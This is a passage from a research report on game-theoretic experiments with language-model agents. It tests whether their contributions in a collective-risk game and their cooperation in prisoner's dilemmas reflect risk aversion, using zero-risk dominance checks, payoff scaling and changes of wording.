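An agent with an r of 0.85 or more would therefore pay the fair share at every positive risk that Huynh and colleagues tested. If r is at least 1, the agent would pay it at any positive risk, because a catastrophe would leave it with zero.

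The result depends heavily on a catastrophe leaving players with nothing. If it left each player 1 unit instead, an agent with logarithmic utility would contribute 20 units only when p was above about 0.19. The result also assumes that the other players contribute their share. An agent that thinks this has a 50% chance of happening, and expects the group to fail otherwise, would need an r of about 0.92 to contribute 20 units at p = 0.1.

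These values are high compared with the risk attitudes researchers have measured in lotteries. GPT-5.6 had an r of about 0.07 in the 20-token gamble. With that r, a player would contribute nothing up to p = 0.4 and the fair share from p = 0.5. In gambles over dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol's r was between 0 and 0.6, which is too low to justify contributing at p = 0.1 or 0.2. Claude Opus 5's r ranged from 0.4 to 1.1, which includes the required value.

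The comparison is loose because it pairs different models, Luna with Sol and Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5. The dollar gambles also always paid something, and the lottery prompts did not describe a group with a target. The possibility of ending with nothing may matter a great deal, as it did for Qwen3-8B. A closer comparison would offer each of the five models a choice between a sure 20 units and a 90% chance of 40, in the same wording as the game.

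Two other studies give reasons not to rule out strong risk aversion based on one lottery. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that standard utility functions fit models trained on human feedback less well than models trained only to follow instructions. If a utility function fits a model poorly, an r estimated from one gamble may not predict the model's choice in another.

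### Contributions at zero risk

At p = 0, the lottery never destroys anything, so a player ends with 40 minus its own contributions whatever the group does. The formula for r doesn't apply here, because both plans have certain results and nobody who prefers more money to less would take 20 over 40.

Other motives for cooperating don't justify contributing either. A contribution doesn't help the other players, because they also keep whatever they haven't paid. An agent that expects its copies to do whatever it does should still contribute nothing, because if all six players pay 20, each ends with 20 instead of 40. An agent also gains nothing by paying early to encourage the others, because their contributions can't affect its payoff.

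Every player in the Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Grok groups contributed something at zero risk (p = 0), and three of those models contributed about as much as they did at any other risk level. Only Luna's players contributed nothing at zero risk, and they contributed the fair share at every positive risk. An agent with logarithmic utility would make the same choices, but so would an agent following a rule of contributing the fair share whenever there is any risk.

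The basic prompt states no goal for the player. Besides the word "must", it uses loaded terms such as "climate account" for the pool and "disaster" for the loss. Huynh and colleagues tried a neutral version, with a "shared account" and a "threshold", and then added an opening paragraph to it. The paragraph described a paid economics experiment and said that only the player's own final cash payoff mattered to it. The average contributions were:

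| Model | Basic, p = 0 | Neutral, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |

Removing the normative words made little difference, so concern for the climate probably doesn't explain the contributions. Stating the goal nearly ended zero-risk contributions for Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced them for Qwen, but barely changed them for Grok.

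When the goal is stated, Claude and Gemini pay almost nothing at zero risk (p = 0) and the fair share at p = 0.1 and 0.9, as a strongly risk-averse agent would. They might equally be following a rule of never risking a total loss. The dominance test can't distinguish these explanations because under either one an agent would pay nothing at p = 0.

Luna's results suggest that it is not strongly risk-averse. A selfish player with an r above 0.85 should pay 20 at p = 0.1 if it expects the others to contribute their share, and a reminder that only its own cash matters gives it no reason to stop. Luna's average contribution fell from 20.0 to 7.7 after the reminder. However, all six copies received the same reminder, so each may have expected the others to contribute less. None of the ten groups reached the target at p = 0.1, compared with nine of ten at p = 0.9. Asking Luna what it expected the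 other players to contribute would have helped show whether those expectations explain the drop.

With ten games per condition, the study can detect a fall from 20.9 to 0.3 but not small differences. Huynh and colleagues treat each game, rather than each player, as an independent observation because the six players in a game share a history. Luna's groups reached the target in nine of ten games at p = 0.6 and five of ten at p = 0.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

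### Payments after the outcome is settled

Contributing also becomes a dominated choice once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. After the group has met the target, another contribution only reduces what the player keeps. When the target is out of reach, another contribution reduces what the player keeps if the group avoids the loss in the lottery, and makes no difference otherwise. As at p = 0, the other players gain nothing from it.

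Huynh and colleagues created such situations by placing one model with five scripted partners who all paid 0 or all paid 4 in every round, without telling the model that they were scripted. Partners who paid 4 added 20 units per round, so the pool reached the target of 120 by the sixth round at the latest. With partners who paid 0, the target was usually out of reach after the sixth round, because the maximum payment from all six players in the remaining four rounds would add only 96. A model can have good reasons to contribute before that point, such as finding out whether its partners will join in, but not after it.

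The figures below are average units per game, from 50 games in each pairing at risks from 0.1 to 0.9:

| Model | Partners pay 0: before settlement | Partners pay 0: after | Partners pay 4: before settlement | Partners pay 4: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 14.2 | 1.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 11.1 | 16.7 | 16.2 |
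| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.1 | 12.3 | 8.1 |

Claude and Gemini had contributed at p = 0, but here they almost always stopped once further payment was useless. Qwen and Grok kept paying. Grok also did so when it played with its own copies, where the pool reached 120 after 6.7 rounds on average and each player then paid another 13 units.

A model might keep paying because it doesn't know that the outcome is settled. The prompt lists every past contribution but not the total, so the model has to add them up. Claude evidently could, because in games among its own copies it paid nothing in the last round 89% of the time when the pool already held 120 and 12% of the time when it didn't. Huynh and colleagues didn't ask Qwen or Grok for the total, or use their software's option to display the pool. Those models' payments would have been the same whether they ignored the total or never calculated it.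 The zero-risk case doesn't have this problem, because a model can recognise that paying is pointless there without doing any arithmetic.

### Responses to partners

By this report's definition, several of these models cooperate strategically. Besides the partners who always paid 0 or 4, Huynh and colleagues used partners who always paid 2. For the four models other than Grok, the partner's behaviour accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model paid across the three kinds of partner. The level of risk and its interaction with the partner's behaviour accounted for at most 5%, compared with half for a player who always made the best response.

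When partners always paid 0 or always paid 4, the best choice was to pay nothing, but no model did so in any of the 500 games. Luna came closest, with partners who always paid 4. Qwen contributed most when its partners contributed nothing, averaging 29.9 units compared with 18.1 when they paid 2. Most of the extra payment came after the target was out of reach, though Qwen may have been trying to make up for the others. Grok's contributions depended mainly on its own first move. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and then usually repeated that amount.

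In a fourth condition, the partners copied the group's average, so in practice they always paid 2. Of all 1,000 scripted games, 186 were exactly optimal, and the model paid 20 in each of them. The models therefore played the best response only when it was also the fair share.

In mixed groups, Luna paid 10.5 units when the other five players were Grok and 19.1 when they were another model. Claude and Gemini also paid less beside Grok, mostly because they stopped after the pool reached the target, whereas Luna paid less from the start. In groups that paid exactly the fair share, one player who underpaid could make the group miss the target. Groups of six Gemini players always reached it, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment.

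In each game, players who contribute less earn more than the others, since all face the same pool and the same lottery. Huynh and colleagues simulated populations in which agents copy those with higher average payoffs. With six agents, Qwen became the most common model, and at p = 0.9 the groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. With thirty agents, Gemini prevailed at moderate and high risk, because agents then met different groups and copied agents outside their own group.

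### Correct answers beside unchanged play

Huynh and colleagues also checked whether the models understood the stakes. In separate calls during games at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, they asked one player which plan gave the higher average cash, paying 2 in every round and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it.

Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At p = 0.1, these three almost always said that paying nothing was worth more, and at p = 0.9 they mostly said the opposite. The players who answered contributed 20.1 units on average at p = 0.1 and 20.3 at p = 0.9. In all 90 of its answers, Qwen said that paying nothing was worth more, even at p = 0.9. Grok answered correctly 46% of the time.

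Claude, Gemini and Luna could have answered the question correctly and played differently without ignoring what they knew to be the right choice. The question is about averages, and a strongly risk-averse agent could correctly say that paying nothing has the higher average and still prefer the sure 20. The question also states what the group will achieve under each plan, which a player has to predict, and it prompts a comparison that the request for a move does not mention. Huynh and colleagues present the result only as a gap between answers and play. They didn't ask the question at p = 0, where risk aversion could not have explained the gap.

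### The harmony game

Dominance tests can also run in the other direction, with defection as the action that always pays less. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, did this with the harmony game, as a check on their main experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player's payoffs were:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
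|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 | 7 |
| Defect | 7 | 3 |

Cooperating gives a player a higher payoff in both columns. The partner receives the same amount in every case, so a player who cares about the partner has even more reason to cooperate. A player who only wants to beat the partner gains nothing by defecting. Only a player who valued harming the partner more than their own payoff would prefer to defect.

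The models played twenty rounds against scripted partners, who were either generous or exploitative. The prompts also gave the partner a good, bad or unknown reputation, and showed a face with a cooperative, neutral or competitive expression after each round. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which do not reason at length before answering, cooperated about 60% of the time, and their choices depended on the partner's reputation, behaviour and expression. The reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round. De Melo and colleagues also tested six open models, none of which cooperated in every round.

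Some of the explanations contain mistakes. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet defected to guarantee "at least 7 points", although it would receive only 3 if its partner also defected. Every model had passed quizzes on the rules beforehand. All five models in Huynh and colleagues' study also answered every question about their game's rules correctly. These questions test whether a model can find a number in the prompt, but not whether it uses that number when choosing.

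Because the harmony game was repeated, defecting wasn't always a mistake. When de Melo and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning, the newer models cooperated with one exception: Claude Sonnet 4.6 defected in round five against a partner who had defected four times in a row, explaining that this might persuade the partner to change. It would lose 4 points in that round if the partner defected again, but would earn 8 points instead of 7 in each later round in which both cooperated. With fifteen rounds left, it would gain points overall if the partner cooperated in at least five of them. The dominance argument is strict only in the last round, when a player can no longer influence the partner's later choices. Contributions at p = 0 don't have this problem, because the other players' responses can't change the contributor's payoff.

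Perfect cooperation in the harmony game could also come from a model that cooperates in every game. The prisoner's dilemma results rule out this explanation for the three reasoning models, which cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. In the last round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting dominates, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated. Claude gave up points but raised its partner's payoff, so concern for the partner or a wish to return generosity could explain its choice. Neither motive could explain a payment at p = 0 that helps nobody.

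The newer models differ from the older ones in training and size as well as in reasoning. They did almost as well with little reasoning, so the difference may come partly from what they learned in training. Huynh and colleagues found a similar division. The two models that kept paying after the outcome was settled, Qwen and Grok, were both versions without a reasoning mode, but two models are too few to establish the cause.

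### Misreading, goals and habits

An agent that makes a dominated choice misunderstands the game, isn't pursuing its own payoff, or both, but the choice alone doesn't show which. The agent may have misread the payoffs, have a goal the researcher did not intend, or be repeating a familiar choice without considering either payoffs or goals.

Misreading is a good explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's error about the 7 points, but not for the contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at zero risk. Both stopped contributing almost entirely when a paragraph stating a goal was added to the prompt, although the rules were the same. They could evidently work out that contributing was useless, unless the added paragraph made them read more carefully.

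An unstated goal fits those two models' choices better. If a model takes its task to be getting the group to 120, it makes sense to pay the fair share even at p = 0. The neutral wording was meant to remove that suggestion, but the prompt still included the phrase "an average of 2 per player per round" and an example of paying 2 every round. Huynh and colleagues removed these hints only at p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, so it remains untested whether the models would still contribute at zero risk with neither a stated goal nor a suggested amount.

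They also tried only one wording of the goal, and only among copies of the same model. Other researchers word the goal quite differently. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that calls the model a rational agent, gives it the goal of maximising its own total payoff over many rounds, and advises it to think carefully about its opponent's strategy. If that prompt changed a model's play, the cause could be the goal, the word "rational" or the advice to think.

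A useful control would be to tell the model to maximise the group's total cash, which at p = 0 also makes contributing nothing the best choice. If contributions fell as much as they did under the selfish goal, the models probably needed a clear objective, not necessarily a selfish one.

Grok is the best candidate for a habit of contributing regardless of risk, since it paid 36.7 units at p = 0 even when told that only its own cash mattered. But the amount it paid depended on the prompt's wording. Averaged over p = 0.1 and 0.9, Grok paid 35.1 units under the basic prompt, 20.6 under a paraphrase with the same rules, and 40.0, everything it had, under a version that no longer suggested an equal split. Removing that suggestion also raised Qwen's average from 18.4 to 34.7. Qwen's groups then reached the target in every game but kept less money, because they paid far more than needed.

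A researcher who wants to infer r from contributions at positive risk should first run the same prompt at p = 0. If the model contributes there, its other contributions can't be read as a measure of risk aversion, because they may have the same cause as the contribution at zero risk. A model that never contributes would pass this check without understanding the game, but it would fail the harmony game.

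## Changing payoffs and wording while keeping the game

A zero-risk check works only in games that have a zero-risk version. Two other checks work in any game with numerical payoffs. One multiplies every payoff by the same number, and the other adds the same number to every payoff. Whether either change should affect an agent's choice depends on the agent's attitude to risk.

A risk-neutral agent compares the actions' average payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies both averages by 10, and adding 100 to every payoff raises both by 100, so the better action stays the same. Multiplying the payoffs also doesn't change the choice of an agent with constant relative risk aversion, the kind that r describes. Its utility for 10x is 10^(1−r) times its utility for x, and this factor applies to both actions. With logarithmic utility, multiplying by 10 adds ln 10 to the utility of every outcome,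 which doesn't change the better action either.

Addition does affect such an agent. With 100 added, Stag in the 9/1/8 game pays 109 or 101 and Hare pays 108. The logarithmic threshold becomes

p = ln(108/101) / ln(109/101) = 0.0670/0.0762 = 0.879,

down from 0.946. An agent with a belief of 0.90 switches from Hare to Stag.

Economists also use a second kind of risk aversion, constant absolute risk aversion, for which the predictions are reversed. Its utility function is −e^(−ax), where a positive a means risk aversion. Adding 100 to x multiplies every utility by the same factor, so it changes nothing. Multiplying x by 10 has the same effect as multiplying a by 10, so the agent becomes more cautious. Its threshold in the 9/1/8 game is (1 − e^(−7a))/(1 − e^(−8a)), which gives the last column below for a = 0.1:

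| Payoffs (Stag high, Stag low, Hare) | Risk-neutral | Logarithmic | Constant absolute risk aversion, a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 8 | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.914 |
| Multiplied by 10: 90, 10, 80 | 0.875 | 0.946 | 0.999 |
| 100 added: 109, 101, 108 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.914 |

An agent of the last type with a belief of 0.95 hunts stag in the original game and hare in the multiplied one.

These predictions assume that the agent counts the added 100 points as part of its payoff. It might instead treat them as points it already has and consider only what the game adds. It would then treat the game as the original 9/1/8 game and keep its threshold of 0.946. A researcher who saw no switch could mistake this agent for one that is risk-neutral or has constant absolute risk aversion.

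The opposite problem arises if an agent counts points from outside the game. An agent with logarithmic utility that already has 100 points when it plays the 9/1/8 game has a threshold of 0.879, as in the last row. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 but leaving the 100 points unchanged raises the threshold to 0.901. With a belief of 0.89, the agent would therefore change its choice, even though it has constant relative risk aversion.

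Noise also complicates multiplication. In the quantal response model, a risk-neutral agent with a belief of 0.95 and a precision of 1 hunts stag 65% of the time. Multiplying the payoffs by 10 makes the difference between the actions ten times as large, which raises the rate to 99.8%. Dividing them by 10 lowers it to about 51%. Adding a constant leaves it at 65%, so addition is the better test for an agent that makes many mistakes.

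Mild risk aversion is again easier to detect when Hare is worth 4. At r = 0.29, adding 100 lowers the threshold from 0.446 to 0.378, compared with a drop from 0.898 to 0.876 in the 9/1/8 game. For a logarithmic agent, the threshold falls from 0.631 to 0.384, so an agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose either action would switch to Stag.

### Ten payoff scales in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

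*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of multiplying the payoffs in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma whose length the players knew. The payoffs were penalties to minimise. Each player lost 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector lost nothing and the cooperator lost 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and changed nothing else in the prompt.

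Five models each played against copies of themselves, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. The prompt told a story of a criminal interrogation, named the actions Option A and Option B, and described the player as either cooperative or selfish. The study has 10,000 games, with 200 for each model at each scale. Cooperation rates at six of the ten scales were:

| Model | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
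|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 37.1% | 42.7% | 45.2% | 40.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 64.4% | 59.8% | 57.6% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 87.2% | 80.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 47.6% | 45.5% | 43.2% | 41.6% | 39.9% | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 81.5% | 63.0% | 80.9% | 65.4% | 86.5% |

The average cooperation rate over the five models rises from 48% at the smallest scale to 60% at the largest. This rise comes entirely from GPT and Grok, so it doesn't show a general tendency to cooperate more when more is at stake. The other three models cooperated less at the largest scale than at the smallest, though Claude's difference is negligible. Every model's rate varied across the ten scales by more than chance would explain.

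The scale affected most of the models even in the first round, when a player has seen only the instructions and the payoffs. Grok's rate of first-round cooperation varied by 76 percentage points across the scales, Gemini's by 37 and Qwen's by 5. The scale may also have affected what the models expected their partner to do.

The effect of scale also differed by language. Between the smallest and largest scales, Claude's cooperation rose from 35% to 46% in English and fell from 65% to 40% in French. The Arabic and Chinese prompts inherited an inconsistency from earlier work. They listed penalties but told the player to maximise its reward. If a model took the numbers as rewards, cooperating would always give a higher reward, since 10 is more than 6 and 2 is more than 0. This makes comparisons between languages unreliable, but the wording within each language stayed the same across scales.

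### Strategy labels

Han and colleagues also compared each player's ten moves with four simple rules: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay, lose-shift. A program first looked for exact matches. Often several rules fit, since a player who cooperates ten times with a cooperative partner could be following any rule except always defect. A small neural network, trained only on simulated play, then picked the closest label among the rules that fit, or among all four if none did.

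By these labels, Grok went from 67% constant defection at the smallest scale to 79% constant cooperation at the largest. The labels for the two conditional rules are much weaker evidence. No rule exactly fitted about 95% of the games labelled tit-for-tat and 97% of those labelled win-stay, lose-shift. The network correctly identified 98.5% of simulated players that made few or no errors, but 81% of those that broke their rule in a fifth of rounds. Claude and GPT also departed from the nearest rule in about a fifth of rounds. A rise in the share of tit-for-tat labels therefore doesn't show that a model has become more responsive to its partner.

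A direct measure of that response is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected, averaged over the model's own previous moves. The difference was 24 percentage points for Claude, 19 for Grok, 17 for Gemini and 14 for GPT, while Qwen cooperated 10 points less often after its partner had cooperated. All five models' choices depended more on their own previous move than on their partner's. Some of that dependence probably comes from the persona, because the calculation pools cooperative and selfish players. If one persona makes a model cooperate in most rounds and the other makes it defect, the model's last move will predict its next one even if the last move has no effect on the next.

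### Risk models and other causes

The scaling results contradict the hypothesis that the agent is risk neutral, chooses accurately and has stable beliefs. They also contradict constant relative risk aversion if the agent applies it to the penalties alone. The function x^(1−r)/(1−r) isn't defined for negative payoffs, so a researcher has to decide how the agent values a loss. If the agent values it by a power of its size, as in the standard version of prospect theory, multiplying all the penalties by the same number still doesn't change the agent's choices.

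Constant absolute risk aversion, however, predicts more defection as the stakes grow. Over ten rounds, a conditional cooperator loses 20 points against another conditional cooperator and 64 against a constant defector. A constant defector loses 54 and 60 against the same opponents. A risk-neutral agent should therefore cooperate conditionally if the probability that its partner is a conditional cooperator rather than a constant defector exceeds 4/38, or 0.105. For an agent with a = 0.01 per penalty point, this threshold is 0.13 with the original penalties, 0.48 when they are multiplied by 10, and above 0.999 when they are multiplied by 100. An agent that becomes more cautious with larger sums, as four models did in the dollar gambles, should also defect more as the stakes grow.

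GPT and Grok did the opposite. A taste for risk would lower the threshold as the penalties grew, but the threshold starts at 0.105, so lowering it could sway only an agent nearly certain that its partner would always defect. Qwen's cooperation declined, as risk aversion predicts, but most of the decline came between scales of 0.1 and 1. Grok's pattern is the hardest to reconcile with any stable attitude to risk. Its cooperation fell from 81.5% to 63.0% and returned to 80.9% as the scale went from 0.25 to 0.5 to 1, and it fell and recovered again around 100.

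Noise doesn't explain Grok's results either. In English, Grok cooperated in 14% of rounds at the smallest payoff scale and in nearly all rounds at scales of 10 and 1,000. If its expectations stayed the same and larger payoffs only made its choices more accurate, cooperation must have been the better action by its own standards at every scale. Grok should then have cooperated in at least half the rounds at the smallest scale, because even a noisy player takes the better action at least half the time.

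The effect of the persona also changed with the scale of the penalties. When no penalty was above 1, all five models cooperated more if the prompt called them selfish than if it called them cooperative. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated over 20 points more with the cooperative persona. Qwen and Grok cooperated more with the selfish persona at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that the interrogation story leaves it unclear whether a cooperative suspect helps their partner or the police. This could explain why Qwen and Grok cooperated more when called selfish, but not why the persona's effect on Claude and Gemini depended on the size of the penalties.

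They offer four possible causes of the scale effect:

- The story and persona stay the same while the numbers change, so the balance between text and payoffs may shift.
- Models may process fractions differently from whole numbers.
- Developers train their models differently after the initial training on text.
- Models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

The evidence so far does little to separate these explanations. With Gemini, writing the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by about one percentage point. Raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 while keeping three decimal places changed it by almost ten points. The number of decimal places is therefore not the main cause for Gemini, though something else about how it processes numbers could be. Han and colleagues propose a prompt that ranks the outcomes without giving numbers.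 Another useful version would omit the persona and the story, since neither is part of the game.

### A human stakes experiment with language models

People respond to stakes in some prisoner's dilemmas. In a 2016 experiment by Yamagishi and colleagues, 162 Japanese students played 30 one-shot games. In each game, they received 100, 200 or 400 yen and could either keep it or give it up so that their partner received double. Cooperation fell as the amount rose.

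A fixed satisfaction from behaving well predicts this fall. If that satisfaction is worth 150 yen, the player gives 100 but keeps 200 and 400. Yamagishi and colleagues interpret their result in a similar way and call it moral bargain-hunting. The players' motive, like the story in the language-model prompt, did not grow with the payoffs. Risk aversion over one's own payoff can't explain the fall, because giving up X yen costs exactly X whatever the partner does. Concern for the partner in proportion to the money can't explain it either. If a player values each yen for the partner as much as w yen of their own, giving X yen is worth 2wX to them and costs X, so they give at every stake if w is above one half.

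In *Homo-silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2025) repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 400 responses from each model, asking about all three stakes in a single prompt. None of the models reproduced the human pattern. GPT-3.5 and Gemini cooperated slightly more at 400 yen than at 100, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek mostly defected at every stake.

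The order of the games mattered more than the stakes for every model except DeepSeek. The other three models cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the stakes. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate dropped from around 80% to around 25% in each of the four orders tested. Always listing the stakes from small to large would have suggested that GPT-3.5 cooperates less as stakes rise, as people do, while always listing them from large to small would have suggested the opposite.

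Order effects can't explain the results of Han and colleagues, because they used a separate game for each scale. They also used a repeated game and covered a 100,000-fold range of stakes, compared with a fourfold range here. In both studies, language models didn't respond to stakes as people do, but their responses showed no common direction across the two.

Polachek and colleagues also compared two descriptions of the game, one about keeping or providing money and the other about strategies A and B. The second description slightly lowered cooperation in three of the models but didn't change how cooperation varied with the stakes. GPT-3.5 was more sensitive to the wording. Both prompts included the payoff matrix because in earlier trials the models had failed to work out the payoffs from the rules.

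### Business meetings and conversations between friends

Larger changes in wording can affect choices even more. *Same Game, Different Story* compares two descriptions of the same payoffs, a meeting between chief executives and a conversation between friends who are looking for a compromise. The rates are the reconstructions by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues from Lorè and Heydari's 2024 charts, not results of a new experiment, and the models are old enough that the figures are mainly of historical interest:

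| Game | GPT-3.5, business | GPT-3.5, friends | GPT-4, business | GPT-4, friends | Llama 2, business | Llama 2, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 9% | 32% | 0% | 99% | 3% | 91% |
| Chicken | 13% | 34% | 0% | 99% | 14% | 93% |
| Stag hunt | 17% | 34% | 82% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Harmony game | 19% | 43% | 100% | 100% | 86% | 100% |

The friendly story raised cooperation in chicken, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma for all three models. A change in risk attitude alone can't explain this, because it should move cooperation in opposite directions in chicken and the stag hunt. A more hopeful belief about the partner can't explain it either, because it should reduce cooperation in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither risk attitude nor an ordinary belief about the partner should affect a selfish player's choice.

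Concern for the partner fits the results better, at least for GPT-4 and Llama 2. The description of friends seeking a compromise strongly suggests such concern, so a model that responds to it may be following the prompt correctly. The aim may differ between the two stories even though the points are the same. A habit of pairing the word "friends" with cooperative actions would also fit the results.

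Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise the comparison with a robustness score, which is 1 if a model chooses each action equally often under both descriptions and 0 if it always switches. A model that gave the same answer to every prompt would therefore score 1. GPT-3.5 has the highest score, partly because it mostly defected whatever the payoffs. Under the business description, it defected in 81% of harmony games, where cooperating always gives the higher payoff.

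They also reduced all the effects by 30%, a safety margin they chose rather than an estimate of the error in the chart readings. After this reduction, the friendly story increases cooperation by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with 44 points from the reconstructed rates themselves. The published interval of 29.7 to 31.6 points doesn't include the chart-reading error, so it makes the result look more precise than it is.

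### Separating wording from risk

If a choice changes when only the wording changes, it is not yet evidence of strategy or risk attitude. GPT-4o-mini almost stopped choosing "Stag" when it was relabeled "Option A", and Grok's contributions in the collective-risk game changed when the rules were paraphrased. In both cases, a researcher who used only one prompt could have attributed the choice to a risk attitude inconsistent with the choices under the other prompt.

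It therefore makes sense to vary the wording before the payoffs. The researcher can write several neutral descriptions of the stag hunt, swap the labels and the order of the actions, and keep only the payoff versions in which the agent's choice stays the same across these changes. The researcher should then test each description with the original payoffs, with the payoffs multiplied by 10, and with 100 added, using a separate conversation for each. In every version, the researcher should ask what the agent expects its partner to do, because larger numbers might change that expectation.

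If the agent switches to Stag when 100 is added to the payoffs, doesn't change its choice when they are multiplied, and states the same belief throughout, constant relative risk aversion is a reasonable explanation. Adding 100 to the payoffs of a lottery with matching odds should then produce the same switch. If it doesn't, the agent probably isn't responding to the riskiness of the payoffs in the game.
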